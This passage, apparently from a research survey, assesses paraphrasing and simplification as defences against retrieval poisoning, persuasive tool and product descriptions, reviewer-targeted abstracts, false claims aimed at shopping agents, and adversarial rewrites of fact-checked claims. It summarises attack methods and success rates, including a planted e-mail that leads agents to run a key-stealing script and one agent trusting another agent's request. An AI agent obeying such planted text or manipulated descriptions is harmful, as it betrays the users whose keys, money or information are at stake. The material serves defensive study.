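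*GitInject* (2026) tested attacks on AI systems that review and change code, and found that rewording the attacks did not change whether they succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, with instructions to keep the attacker's goal. Like the originals, all the paraphrases succeeded in a configuration file that the agent reads for its instructions, and all failed in the description of a proposed code change. The test used one model and ran each paraphrase once, and a defensive paraphraser would have no reason to preserve the attacker's goal so carefully. Still, where the text appeared mattered far more for these attacks than how it was worded, and paraphrasing a document does not change how much authority the agent gives to the document's location.

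## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems

An attacker can reach an agent that opens its user's latest e-mail by sending a message. Reaching a model through a retrieval system is harder, because a planted document competes with thousands or millions of others and the model reads only the few that the system fetches. As a defence, the system can paraphrase the user's question before the search or the retrieved documents after it. Researchers have tried both, mostly with small effects.

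### Two tests for a planted document

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, split the attacker's problem into two conditions. Suppose the attacker wants a system to answer "Tim Cook" when somebody asks who runs OpenAI. The system must fetch the planted document for that question, and the document must then lead the target model to the false answer. The chance of success is therefore a product:

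$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{fetched})$$

Most systems fetch documents by comparing embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way. The system computes the arrows for its documents in advance. When a question comes in, it computes the question's arrow and fetches the documents whose arrows are closest to it in direction, often five of them.

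Rewording the question changes its embedding vector slightly but leaves the documents' vectors unchanged. This helps mainly when it pushes the planted document out of the top five results. Rewording the retrieved documents happens after the search, so it helps only if the reworded text has less influence on the target model's answer.

### Rewording the question

Zou and colleagues' simplest attack copies the target question word for word and follows it with a passage, written by GPT-4, that supports the wrong answer. The copied question moves the text's embedding closer to the question's. The researchers planted five such texts per question, and the system retrieved five texts, so all of them could be the attacker's. To test paraphrasing as a defence, they had GPT-4 reword each question in five ways. The models that answered the questions are long out of date, but the table still shows how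 rewording affects retrieval.

| Question set | Attack success, original question | Attack success, reworded | Planted share of fetched texts, original | Planted share, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 87% | 96% | 83% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 79% | 89% | 70% |

On Natural Questions, about four of the five retrieved texts were still the attacker's after the question was paraphrased. On HotpotQA, all the retrieved texts were still the attacker's, yet the attack's success rate fell by six points. The target model in this test also answered the paraphrased question, so paraphrasing could change the answer as well as the retrieval. A system that used the paraphrased question only for retrieval would lose that small benefit.

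An attacker can get planted text retrieved without copying the question. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, from January 2026, the planted text begins with a fragment of about ten tokens, optimised for similarity to the target question. The search for a fragment uses only the embedding model's output. Each round tries 5,000 fragments, keeps the best fifth and draws the next 5,000 mostly from the tokens in the ones it kept. Thirty rounds cost about 21 cents per question with one of OpenAI's embedding models. Without a fragment, the planted text never reached the top five results in any of the 11 collections tested.

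The study's paraphrasing test measured retrieval alone, as the share of questions for which the planted text was among the five fetched. A small paraphrasing model produced five versions of each question. On eight of the 11 collections, the share stayed above 90%. On MSMARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, it went from 69.8% to 67.9%. (The paper's text counts this among the larger drops, but it is under two points.)

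The exception was TREC-COVID, where the share fell to about 44%, compared with 87.6% in the study's main test without a defence. The collection has 171,000 texts about a single disease, so many genuine documents lie close to any question, and the planted text outranked them by only a small margin. With a five-token fragment, the attack reached the top five for just 7.6% of questions, whereas on NFCorpus, another biomedical collection, it did so for every question. A planted text that narrowly outranks its rivals can lose its place when rewording slightly changes the question's vector. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the attack was also fairly weak on MSMARCO, where rewording made almost no difference.

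Elsewhere, the fragment seems to work like a set of subject words. When the researchers scattered its tokens at random through the planted text, several embedding models still ranked the text in the top five more than 80% of the time. OpenAI's model, which is more sensitive to word order, did so only 6% of the time. If an embedding mostly reflects which subjects a text mentions, a paraphrased question will still have an embedding close to that of the planted text.

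Not knowing which embedding model a system uses can hinder an attacker more than rewording does. Fragments optimised on a small Qwen model reached the top five results on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time. Fragments optimised on OpenAI's model transferred better, reaching the top five an average of 74% of the time across the models tested.

### Why averaging over paraphrases works

An attacker who expects the question to be reworded can optimise the planted text for many versions of it at once. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* did this by maximising the text's similarity to the average embedding of a set of paraphrases, and tested it on paraphrases outside that set. On MSMARCO, the planted text ranked in the top five results for 79.1% of reworded questions.

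To see why this works, write the embedding of the $i$-th paraphrase as $u_i = t + e_i$. Here $t$ is the part that all the paraphrases share, roughly the subject of the question, and $e_i$ is the part that comes from the particular wording. The average of $n$ paraphrases is

$$\bar{u} = t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the wording parts point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the average of $n$ of them is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as a typical one, or about a fifth as long with 25 paraphrases. A document optimised to match $\bar{u}$ therefore mostly matches $t$. A new paraphrase has a different wording part but the same $t$, so the document still matches it.

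Real paraphrases are less varied than this, because a paraphraser tends to reuse certain words and constructions. That doesn't help the defender much. If the attacker uses the same paraphraser, these patterns appear in all the training paraphrases and become part of $t$.

As with Zhan and colleagues' adaptive attacks, the rise on MSMARCO from 69.8% without a defence to 79.1% with one doesn't show that the defence helped the attacker, because the two figures are for different planted texts. Results on MSMARCO also varied a lot with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points in the main test.

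Agents often reword questions before searching, even when nobody has added a defence. In the same study, agents answered questions from an e-mail archive that contained planted messages. In one of four tasks with a single GPT-4o agent, a message that repeated the user's question reached the top five search results only 56% of the time, because the agent searched in its own words. In the other three tasks, repeating the question was enough to get the message into the top five. The optimised fragment got the message there every time in all four tasks, although the attacker had optimised it for the user's question rather than the agent's searches.

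One e-mail told the agent to run a script that would steal the user's login keys. A single GPT-4o agent retrieved the e-mail every time but ran the script in 2% to 4% of trials. In a system where several GPT-4o agents shared the work, with a template adapted to that system, the script ran in up to 80% of trials. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code trusted a request from another agent and never saw the e-mail behind it. Rewording the user's question does not prevent this, because the request between agents comes after the search.

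### Vague answers and rerankers

Attackers can also plant documents to make answers useless instead of false. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that describe made-up disagreements between sources, so that the target model gives a fluent but noncommittal answer. A user may attribute such an answer to gaps in the collection and not suspect an attack.

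Rewording the question lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 96.74% to 91.30%, a difference of about five questions in a set of at most 100. The system still fetched the planted document for 93.5% of the reworded questions. The planted documents begin with a copy of the target question but can work without it. In a separate test on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 80.77% of the time with the copy and 74.36% without it.

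Changing how the system searches can be a stronger defence than rewording the question. Many systems first fetch perhaps 100 documents, then use a second model, a reranker, to choose the best five. An embedding model processes the question and each document separately, whereas a reranker processes them together and can detect that a question copied into a document doesn't fit the text around it.

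Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers only on unpoisoned examples and appended the user's question to every candidate document, which cancels the advantage a poisoned document gains by copying the question. With Llama3-8B as the target model on Natural Questions, one such reranker cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' simplest attack from 72.6% to 34.8%. Rewording the question as well lowered it only slightly more, to 30.4%.

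Those planted texts were written without regard to a reranker. Yang and colleagues then wrote texts to suit one, with the false answer at the start, an encyclopaedic tone and no digressions, which required no access to the system. The new texts succeeded on 63.0% of questions with the reranker in place and 53.0% when the system also reworded the question. An attacker who had the reranker's parameters could raise these rates to 72.2% and 63.8% by altering about 1% of the characters. Rewording the question therefore lowered the success rate by 10.0 points for the first version and 8.4 for the second, compared with four for the older attack, but most of the attacks still worked.

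### Rewording the documents

In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of rewording against the same attacks. They planted one document for each of 1,000 biomedical questions, and GPT-4o mini answered the questions and did the rewording. The attackers didn't know how users would phrase their questions, so they worked from invented ones.

The paper's success rates count only the cases in which the system fetched the planted document. Multiplying them by the retrieval rates gives the number of successful attacks per 1,000 questions:

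| Attack | No defence | Question reworded | Documents reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, a persuasive false document | 593 | 558 | 563 |
| PoisonedRAG, a question followed by a false passage | 392 | 379 | 391 |
| Planted instruction | 232 | 219 | 234 |
| Corpus Poisoning, with tokens optimised for retrieval | 248 | 201 | 301 |

Paraphrasing the documents made almost no difference to PoisonedRAG or the planted instruction. It lowered MIRAGE's total by 30, a drop small enough that chance could account for much of it. The result for the planted instruction differs from Liu and colleagues' older test, where paraphrasing by GPT-4 often ruined the attacker's task. GPT-4o mini evidently preserved the instruction better.

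Rewording the question did little because the attackers had never seen the original, so both wordings were new to them. The system fetched MIRAGE's document for 75.7% of the original questions and 74.3% of the reworded ones.

### How MIRAGE makes a false claim persuasive

MIRAGE starts from a genuine document, lists its facts and has a model rewrite the document with a chosen fact changed. It then works in questions that different kinds of reader might ask, from novices to analysts, so that the document's embedding matches many phrasings of a query on the subject instead of just one.

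The last stage makes the false document more likely to be retrieved and more persuasive. A stand-in for the target model reads the genuine document next to the false one and answers a question. A judge model decides whether the answer supports the false claim and explains why. Another model uses that explanation to revise the false document, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds.

When Chen and colleagues left the judge's verdicts out of the score that guides the revisions, the system fetched the planted document for 80.3% of questions, up from 75.7%, but the attack's success rate fell from 59.3% to 49.3%. The attack succeeded more often with the verdicts included because the documents were more persuasive once fetched.

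These documents are persuasive mostly because of their content. They state the false claim clearly, surround it with true facts from the genuine document and give reasons to believe it. A faithful paraphrase keeps all of this, just as it would keep the invented recall in the kettle review. Toning down the text might weaken a bold false claim, but it would be a poor defence against Zhang and colleagues' attack, which works by making the answer less certain.

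Fetching more documents, so that genuine ones outnumber the planted one, barely changed MIRAGE's overall success rate in a test by Chen and colleagues. When they raised the number from five to 20, the share of cases that produced the false answer, among those where the system fetched the planted document, fell from 78.34% to 62.78%. They report this as a decline in the attack's effect. But the larger selection was also more likely to include the planted document, which the system now fetched for 95.1% of questions. The two changes offset each other, and the number of successful attacks went from 593 to 597 per 1,000 questions.

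### When the paraphraser comes too late

Corpus Poisoning's successes rose from 248 to 301 per 1,000 when the system paraphrased its documents, and a rise of that size is unlikely to be chance. The attack adds tokens that bring a document closer to the expected questions but make it read badly. The system paraphrased the document only after retrieving it, so those tokens had already got it through the search. The paraphraser probably then removed them and gave the target model a cleaner version of the false claim, though Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

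The odd tokens also help a defender detect poisoned documents. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a detector on the original texts, it caught 86.4% of the Corpus Poisoning documents without flagging any genuine ones. It caught only 2.6% of MIRAGE's. A detector run after the paraphraser would have much less evidence to use, so a system that uses both should run the detector first.

Rewording could affect both retrieval and the answer if the system reworded each document when adding it to the collection, before computing its embedding. Zou and colleagues decided against rewording their collection because of the computation required, and the other tests described here don't establish how well it would work.

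*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports a masking experiment on a collection of financial texts. Replacing ten randomly chosen tokens with a placeholder had no effect on retrieval, but replacing the ten optimised tokens noticeably reduced it. This suggests that a paraphraser would also reduce retrieval if it dropped those tokens as meaningless. But it might keep them, because many are ordinary words on the subject, such as "business", the most common one in these fragments. In Ji and colleagues' test on jailbreaks, Vicuna turned most of the noisy suffixes into readable instructions, and a paraphraser could similarly turn a string of subject words into a sentence about the subject.

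Paraphrasing would probably also remove the altered characters in Yang and colleagues' strongest attack. Without them, the attack's success rate with the reranker would be close to the unaltered version's 63.0%, instead of 72.2%. A document like MIRAGE's has few such details for paraphrasing to remove. Rewording the whole collection also has a lasting drawback for ordinary users. If the paraphraser drops a dosage or a date and the system keeps only the new version, that detail is missing from every later answer.

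## Tool descriptions and papers worded to win a model's choice

Sellers, software developers and researchers may all want a language model to prefer their work to others'. They can word their text to win that preference without planting any instructions, and sometimes without saying anything false. A paraphraser told to remove instructions then has nothing to remove. The system also can't tell which texts were worded this way, so it has to rewrite all of them.

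### Why wording can decide a choice

An agent choosing among tools usually can't inspect their code, so the supplier's text is its main evidence of quality. *MPMA* (2025) describes an attack on tool choice. In one example, an agent picks a weather tool and explains that the tool is the best in the world, repeating the claim in the supplier's description.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured the effect of wording with pairs of tools that did the same thing. When one tool's description included an added sentence calling it the most effective for its purpose, GPT-4.1 used that tool 4.4 times as often as the other. Adding a claim that the tool was actively maintained gave a ratio of 4.3. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the ratios were 3.2 and 1.8.

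Such small additions can matter because the options are so close. A model turns its scores for the possible choices into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If five tools start with equal scores and better wording adds $\delta$ to one of them, its probability becomes

$$p = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + 4}$$

This probability is 20% when $\delta$ is 0, 45% when it is 1.2 and 82% when it is 2.9. But if one of the rivals is clearly the right tool and starts 5 points ahead, adding 1.2 raises the tuned tool's probability to only about 2%. Wording therefore has the most influence when the options are otherwise closely matched. Similarly, when a model grades papers, wording that shifts its judgement slightly can change the grade of a paper near a boundary.

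Fluent wording also works on models the attacker has never tested. In *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), rewriting a product description in a more authoritative tone raised the product's average position on all four language models that ranked the lists. On Llama-3.1-8B, the product rose by 8.3% of the list's length, or a little under one place in a list of ten. Suffixes optimised using that model's own parameters gained only 1.3% to 3.1%, because the ranking prompt differed from the one used to optimise them.

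### ToolTweak and the objective rewrite

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack in which a language model rewrites one tool's name and description. The tests cover ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and checking e-mail addresses, each with five real tools and 100 user requests. Over ten rounds, the model is given how often an agent chose the tool and revises the text, and the attacker keeps the most successful version. The paper compares this attack with a handwritten suffix, adapted from Faghih and colleagues, that praises the tool, recommends using it whenever possible and claims that it is maintained and widely trusted.

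In the defence, the agent's own model rewrites all five descriptions before the agent chooses, but leaves the tools' names and input formats unchanged. Its instructions are to be as objective as possible, remove opinions and attempts at manipulation, keep the essential information and add nothing. Because the model may discard part of the meaning, the result is not a faithful paraphrase.

The table shows how often agents picked the promoted tool. An agent with no preference among the tools would pick each one 20% of the time. *BiasBusters* (2025) treats an even split as the ideal when several tools can do the job.

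| Agent's model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, rewritten | ToolTweak, no defence | ToolTweak, rewritten | ToolTweak tuned against the rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 68.6% | 30.2% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.1% | 21.3% | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76.4% | 37.5% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.4% | 22.7% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
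| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 20.4% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.2% | 32.7% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |

With no attack, the average was between 18.8% and 20.1% on every model. This doesn't show that the agents were impartial, because the shares of five competing tools add up to about 100%, so their average is close to 20% even if the agent always picks the same one.

Rewriting nearly eliminated the suffix's advantage on Gemini, Grok and Llama, and removed at least two-thirds of it on DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Qwen. The suffix is easy to remove because it is a separate block of praise that doesn't describe what the tool does. But its claims about maintenance and the number of users sound factual, so a rewriter might keep them, which could explain why some of the advantage remained on the last three models.

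After paraphrasing, ToolTweak's descriptions kept between 38% and 81% of their advantage over the no-attack rate. Sneh and colleagues had told the attacking model to build the bias into factual-sounding claims and comparisons that would survive rewording. So even the attack in the fourth column was partly designed to withstand paraphrasing, though the model had never tested its text against a paraphraser. A rewriter that must keep essential information is unlikely to delete a plausible claim about coverage or accuracy.

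The defence rewrites only the description, so the tool also keeps its promotional name, such as BestWeather for a weather tool in one of the paper's illustrations. Names can matter even without praise. Given two otherwise identical tools numbered 1 and 2, Qwen2.5-7B chose number 1 in 72.6% of cases, averaged over the order in which the tools appeared. Nobody measured how much of ToolTweak's remaining advantage came from names, but repeating the test with neutral names would show this.

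### How much an informed attacker recovers

When the attacking model could test its text against an agent with the rewriter switched on, the attack worked better on all six models. On Llama and Qwen, it slightly exceeded the rates ToolTweak reached with no defence. On the other four, it recovered between 63% and 90% of the original advantage.

Rewriting still helped somewhat on Llama and Qwen, where the handwritten suffix was the stronger attack when there was no defence. With the best attack in the table for each condition, rewriting cut the attacker's rate from 61.2% to 46.7% on Qwen and from 38.1% to 34.4% on Llama. The largest fall was on Grok, from 89.4% to 44.8%, while the rate on gpt-oss fell by only 8.5 points. Ten rounds is a short search, so a more persistent attacker might recover more of the lost success.

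The adaptive figures may also slightly overstate the attack's success. Each is the best result from several versions measured on 100 requests, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. The same applies to the ToolTweak figures without the defence. For the fourth column, Sneh and colleagues ran the winning text again with the rewriter on, so a small part of the drop there may be due to chance rather than the rewriting.

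When every tool description is paraphrased, a clumsy rewrite of an honest one could help the attacker. The first section explained that the best possible attack can't normally gain from a paraphraser, but that assumes the rest of the prompt stays the same. The defence brought the agent's choices closer to an even split for 88% of the attacked tools on DeepSeek, but only 42% on Llama.

Later attacks are harder to recognise. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) tuned tool descriptions on one model, with instructions to keep the language natural, and then used them on others. Their malicious tool replaced the honest one it imitated in up to 92.13% of cases on GPT-5. In most of their tests only those two tools suited the request, so choosing evenly between them would have given about 50%. People found the malicious descriptions about as unsuspicious as the honest ones, and none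 of five automated detectors flagged more than 4.25% of them in the main test. Dai and colleagues tested detectors, not rewriters, but text this close to an honest description probably contains little that an objective rewrite would remove.

### Product listings that argue

Neutral rewriting did much better against sellers who append a long argument to a product listing. The attack in *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds either step-by-step reasoning or an invented customer review, then revises it until a model ranks the product first or five rounds have passed. One such review, which described the buyer's needs, criticised two named rivals and ended with a verdict, moved a car engine hose from tenth place to first.

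In a test of 240 attacks on Amazon listings, the promoted product reached the top three in 48.7% of cases without a defence and 7.9% after every listing had been paraphrased. Without an attack, the same kind of product reached the top three for 7.1% of queries in the larger set from which the test cases came, so paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attacks' benefit.

Cutting every description to 500 characters worked even better, lowering the rate to 5.0%. The attacks were long and came after the original description. A typical attacked listing had 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for one without an attack. Much of their effect evidently came from the extra text, which is easier to remove than a bias spread through a short tool description. The sellers had not adapted their text to either defence.

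Both defences affected honest sellers. Paraphrasing changed every listing and pushed 43 of 1,078 honest items (4.0%) out of the top three. Yu and colleagues' own method, which detects persuasive structure and moves suspicious listings to the bottom, displaced six and let only 0.4% of attacked products into the top three. (TopCited.ai, one of the authors' affiliations, already uses the method commercially.)

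The detector did worse when the persuasion was less obvious. Yu and colleagues also tried single rewrites that added invented quotations, citations or statistics, adopted a confident tone or repeated keywords. Only 51 of these got a product into the top three. Paraphrasing stopped 35 of them, and the detector stopped 10. Paraphrasing also removed from the top three 30 of 44 products that had got there after harmless improvements to the style of their descriptions. That is damage if a platform wants to reward clear writing, but it might not be if rankings are meant to depend only on the product.

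### An abstract reworded for a model reviewer

Some conferences have begun trying out language models in peer review, which gives authors a reason to write for the models. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) tested whether an author could raise a paper's score by rewording only the abstract, without changing its claims.

The attack works as follows:

1. A language model writes eight paraphrases of the abstract.
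2. A filter discards any that stray too far from the original meaning or read unnaturally.
3. The reviewer model scores the whole paper eight times with each remaining abstract, and the attack averages the scores.
4. The attacking model sees the paraphrases with their scores and writes eight more. After 32 rounds, the author keeps the best abstract found.

Kaneko used papers that the conferences had not accepted and that the model reviewers also scored poorly. At ICLR, where scores run from 0 to 10, rewording the abstracts raised the average from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the attacking model. At NeurIPS, where scores run from 1 to 6, the average rose from 2.3 to between 2.9 and 4.8. Three doctoral students judged that the reworded abstracts kept the original meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrases did.

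Part of the gain depended on the particular reviewer. The average score across conferences was 2.7 for the original papers, 4.2 to 4.5 when the same model guided the search and gave the final score, and 3.2 to 3.8 when one model guided the search and another gave the final score. Keeping the reviewer's identity secret would therefore reduce the gain but not remove it.

When Kaneko had the tuned abstract paraphrased again before review, the score fell only part of the way back, although this should be close to an ideal case for paraphrasing because the claims stay the same. One reason may be that ordinary paraphrases also scored 0.2 to 0.5 points above the originals at the four conferences for which Kaneko gives a figure, perhaps because models tend to give higher scores to text in their own style. If so, another paraphrase can't be expected to restore the original score. It may also preserve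 features that raise the score but don't depend on exact words, such as the order of the results.

Kaneko then considered a defender who doesn't know which part of a paper the author has tuned, and so paraphrases between one and ten randomly chosen paragraphs. This helped less than paraphrasing the abstract, although the score fell gradually as the defender paraphrased more paragraphs.

The random choice always excluded the abstract, so the tuned text reached the reviewer intact in every case. The test suggests that part of the abstract's advantage depends on the exact text around it, but it doesn't show what happens when a defender sometimes paraphrases the abstract itself. A real defender could paraphrase the abstract every time, since it is an obvious place to look, but an author could respond by tuning the introduction. The abstracts in these tests came from searches against an undefended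 reviewer, and an author who expected a paraphraser could score each candidate after paraphrasing it.

### Claims that steer a shopping agent

A tuned description can also win by giving a false reason to reject its rival. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, from September 2026, tested this on agents that shop through Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographic signatures to show that a user authorised a purchase and that nobody altered it afterwards. A merchant's listing might falsely say that the cheaper of two suitable products has been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. If the agent believes this and chooses the more expensive product, the signatures are still valid and the cart matches the listing.

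The success rates given earlier for ninety scenarios and ten languages come from varying the attacker's wording, not from testing a paraphrase defence. A rewriter that removes opinions to make text objective would have none to remove from a statement that a product had been discontinued.

The attack's success rate varied widely between models: 23.3% to 73.3% across seventeen Google models, 41.1% on GPT-5.5, and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5, which sometimes checked availability with the merchant instead of accepting the claim. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, an explicit instruction to favour a product worked in 7 of 90 scenarios, while a factual claim worked in 9 of 32. The scenarios were not the same, but the difference suggests that training a model to ignore planted instructions may not teach it to doubt planted claims.

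Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest claim all eight times when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same claim from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. Three other claims on fetched pages led it to recommend that product in 7, 11 and 12 of 12 trials. It never did so when the page contained no such claim.

The researchers' own defence leaves the text alone and compares prices. If the user has set no budget, the agent must ask before buying the more expensive of two products that fit the request. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated purchases in their test. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the user had set no budget, but none of the eight with a budget.

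## Fact-checking and moderation pipelines attacked by rewriting

Attackers use language models to paraphrase false claims or abusive posts until automated fact-checkers or content filters accept them. Earlier tests on classifiers, such as *Text Laundering*, showed that paraphrasing can undo synonym swaps. But a fluent rewrite has no odd words to remove, and in a November 2025 study ordinary paraphrasing reversed few such attacks. Rewriting each claim in plain language looks more promising, though only one group appears to have tested it.

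### From claim to verdict

A fact-checking pipeline takes in a claim of a sentence or two, fetches evidence and checks the claim against it. Given the claim "The state cut its school budget by half last year", the system might search for the budget, find that spending fell by 4%, and return "false". Older systems search a fixed collection and use a small classifier to give the verdict. Newer ones, as Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DECEIVE-AFC*, use a language model to interpret the claim, write queries for a web search and summarise the results.

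An attacker might plant false documents among the evidence, as in the attacks on retrieval systems, but rewording the claim requires access only to the input box. The rewording may cause the search to miss the budget figures, or keep the model from detecting that the figures contradict the claim even when the search finds them.

Changing single words or letters seldom disrupts a fact-checker's search engine or its language model, since both cope with misspellings and synonyms. Programs that swap words also need a classifier's probabilities to identify which words matter, but a fact-checking service usually returns only a verdict. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested four such programs against three modern fact-checkers, and none succeeded more than 3.90% of the time.

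That figure somewhat understates the threat, because the programs took their probabilities from a stand-in classifier that fetches no evidence. Ou and colleagues tried misspellings and look-alike characters that don't require such a classifier, and these succeeded 4.3% to 12.1% of the time on three other web-searching systems. Their fluent rewrites succeeded 18.8% to 31.4% of the time on the same systems.

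### Ten tries and a yes-or-no answer

Bethany and colleagues attacked four systems with 500 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. One GPT-4o agent rewrites a claim, automated checks test whether the rewrite is readable and keeps the meaning, and the target system returns "true" or "false". An attempt succeeds if the system rates a false claim true or a true claim false. If it fails, a second GPT-4o agent studies the failures and revises the first agent's instructions. The attacker gets ten tries per claim, at a total cost of about 30 to 50 cents.

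The last column of the table gives the results of the plain-language defence, which comes later in this section.

| System | How it finds evidence | Accuracy on original claims | Attack success | Attack success, claims simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | Web search | 86.2% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ICL | Web search | 71.2% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | Web search | 82.4% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
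| ClaimBuster | Keyword matching | 61.0% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

The success rates cover only claims each system had originally judged correctly, as Bethany and Chiang (2025) explain in *CAMOUFLAGE*, the first version of the study. If the other verdicts stay wrong, the attack cuts Verifact's accuracy from 82.4% to about 49% and Perplexity's from 86.2% to about 69%. That version reported the same rates in May 2025, so the three "modern" systems run on models that are now well out of date.

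Most of the success came from fluent rewriting. Without the second agent, the attacker still succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92% of claims on the three web-searching systems, and learning from failures added four to ten percentage points. An attacker also does not need to query the real target. Ou and colleagues refined their rewrites on a stand-in, GPT-4o with web search, and then used them on systems they had not attacked before, so limiting queries per user would not stop this kind of attack.

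### Why some pipelines are easier to fool

Bethany and colleagues link vulnerability to how a system searches, how closely it ties the search to the verdict, and how accurate it is initially. Four systems are too few to separate these causes, and initial accuracy fits the results poorly, since Verifact was more accurate than ICL on the original claims but easier to fool. The search method sets ClaimBuster apart from the other three, but it can't explain the twofold difference in vulnerability between Perplexity and Verifact, which both search the web.

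A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a system judges claims well. About 85% of the claims in the dataset are false, so a program that always answered "false" would be nearly as accurate as Perplexity, and no rewrite could change its answer. Bethany and Chiang note that all four systems lean towards "false", so some of their resistance to attack may come from this bias.

ClaimBuster's 97.02% also needs careful interpretation, because the system often answered that it had too little information and the researchers counted this as an error. That error is less serious than calling a false claim true. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes content-moderation pipelines in which an automated filter handles most posts and may pass doubtful ones to a person. In a fact-checker built that way, undecided claims would take up staff time.

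Ordinary rewording also harms keyword search less than ClaimBuster's result suggests. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite tweets and searched for matching fact-checks. On one dataset, a standard keyword method lost less than one point of ranking quality under ordinary rewording, 12.4 points when the model replaced every name in the tweet, and about 15 when it added typing errors. Nobody chose these rewrites because they defeated the search, whereas Bethany and colleagues' attacker could keep trying until one did.

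The choice of claims may also matter. Ou and colleagues found that a web-searching model can often find a published fact-check containing the original claim and its verdict. PolitiFact's claims all have such an article, so some of the accuracy on original claims probably comes from looking up the answer. Rewording may work partly by preventing the search from finding the article. It could not work this way on newly invented falsehoods, which have no published fact-check.

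### Is it still the same claim?

The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and more hedged. They were also harder to read. On a standard readability scale, the reading level rose from roughly that of a 13-year-old to that of a college student.

The success rates may be too high, because hedging can turn a false claim into a true one. If a rewrite says only that some people reportedly think the state halved its school budget, it may be true even though the original claim is false, and a system that rates it "true" has arguably made no mistake. Bethany and colleagues used two similarity scores and a GPT-4o check to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, and set the score thresholds from people's judgements of 200 pairs of claims, but nobody checked the successful rewrites by hand.

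Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, measured how much attack success rates can be inflated by counting rewrites that no longer make the false claim. They had two language models rewrite 400 false claims in five ways, tested the rewrites on two verifiers that always received the same evidence, and checked whether each rewrite still contained the original falsehood. In the worst case, rewrites by the small model Mistral-7B changed the verdict 78.40% of the time, but only 0.27% did so while keeping the false claim. Filtering by similarity did not solve the problem. When GPT-4.1 left out or weakened details, 41.07% of its rewrites changed one verifier's verdict and 40.27% did so and passed a similarity filter, but only 2.13% were valid attacks.

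The inflation was much smaller for some other attacks. GPT-4.1's more complex rewrites fooled the older of the two verifiers 57.10% of the time, and 51.66% of all the rewrites did so with the falsehood intact. Bethany and colleagues also used a strong model, and their separate check on meaning should have removed the worst cases, so their true success rates are probably somewhat lower than reported but not close to zero.

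### Rewriting every claim in plain language

The successful rewrites were harder to read, so Bethany and colleagues tried putting a simplifier in front of each system. The simplifier was GPT-4o, instructed to keep the exact meaning and facts, remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers, use simple and direct language, and keep the text natural. Attack success fell by about 65% on ICL, 48% on both Verifact and Perplexity, and 40% on ClaimBuster.

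An open-ended paraphrase might have helped less than simplification. A faithful paraphraser keeps the attacker's hedges and asides, since they are part of what the text says, and has no particular reason to make the sentence shorter or plainer. A simplifier pushes every text towards the kind of bare statement that the attacker started with and that a search engine handles well. Similarly, in Ji and colleagues' jailbreak tests, summaries stopped more of the readable attacks than paraphrases did.

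Fact-checkers already use rewriting of this kind for ordinary input. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) reviews methods that turn a messy social-media post into a clear claim, make a sentence understandable without its context, or convert a question into a better search query. Unlike a request to "paraphrase this", these methods adapt the text to the next step of the pipeline.

A small experiment by Cen and colleagues supports the idea of moving the text back towards the original. They took 40 rewrites that had fooled a verifier by changing the claim, and had GPT-4.1 restore the lost meaning with as few edits as possible. Only nine still fooled the verifier. However, GPT-4.1 had a diagnosis of what the attacker had changed, which a simplifier in a working system would not have.

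That missing information also limits how much simplification can help a weak search. The simplifier recovered a little over half of the lost readability on each of the four systems, yet 58.28% of attacks on ClaimBuster still succeeded. If an attacker changes "school budget" to "education funding", the simplifier may well keep the new phrase because it is already plain. A keyword search will then still miss a stored fact-check that uses the original phrase, leaving the comparison step with nothing useful to compare. Magomere and colleagues found that even in a better search system, a strong reranker could only partly make up for what the first search had missed.

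### What the simplifier test left out

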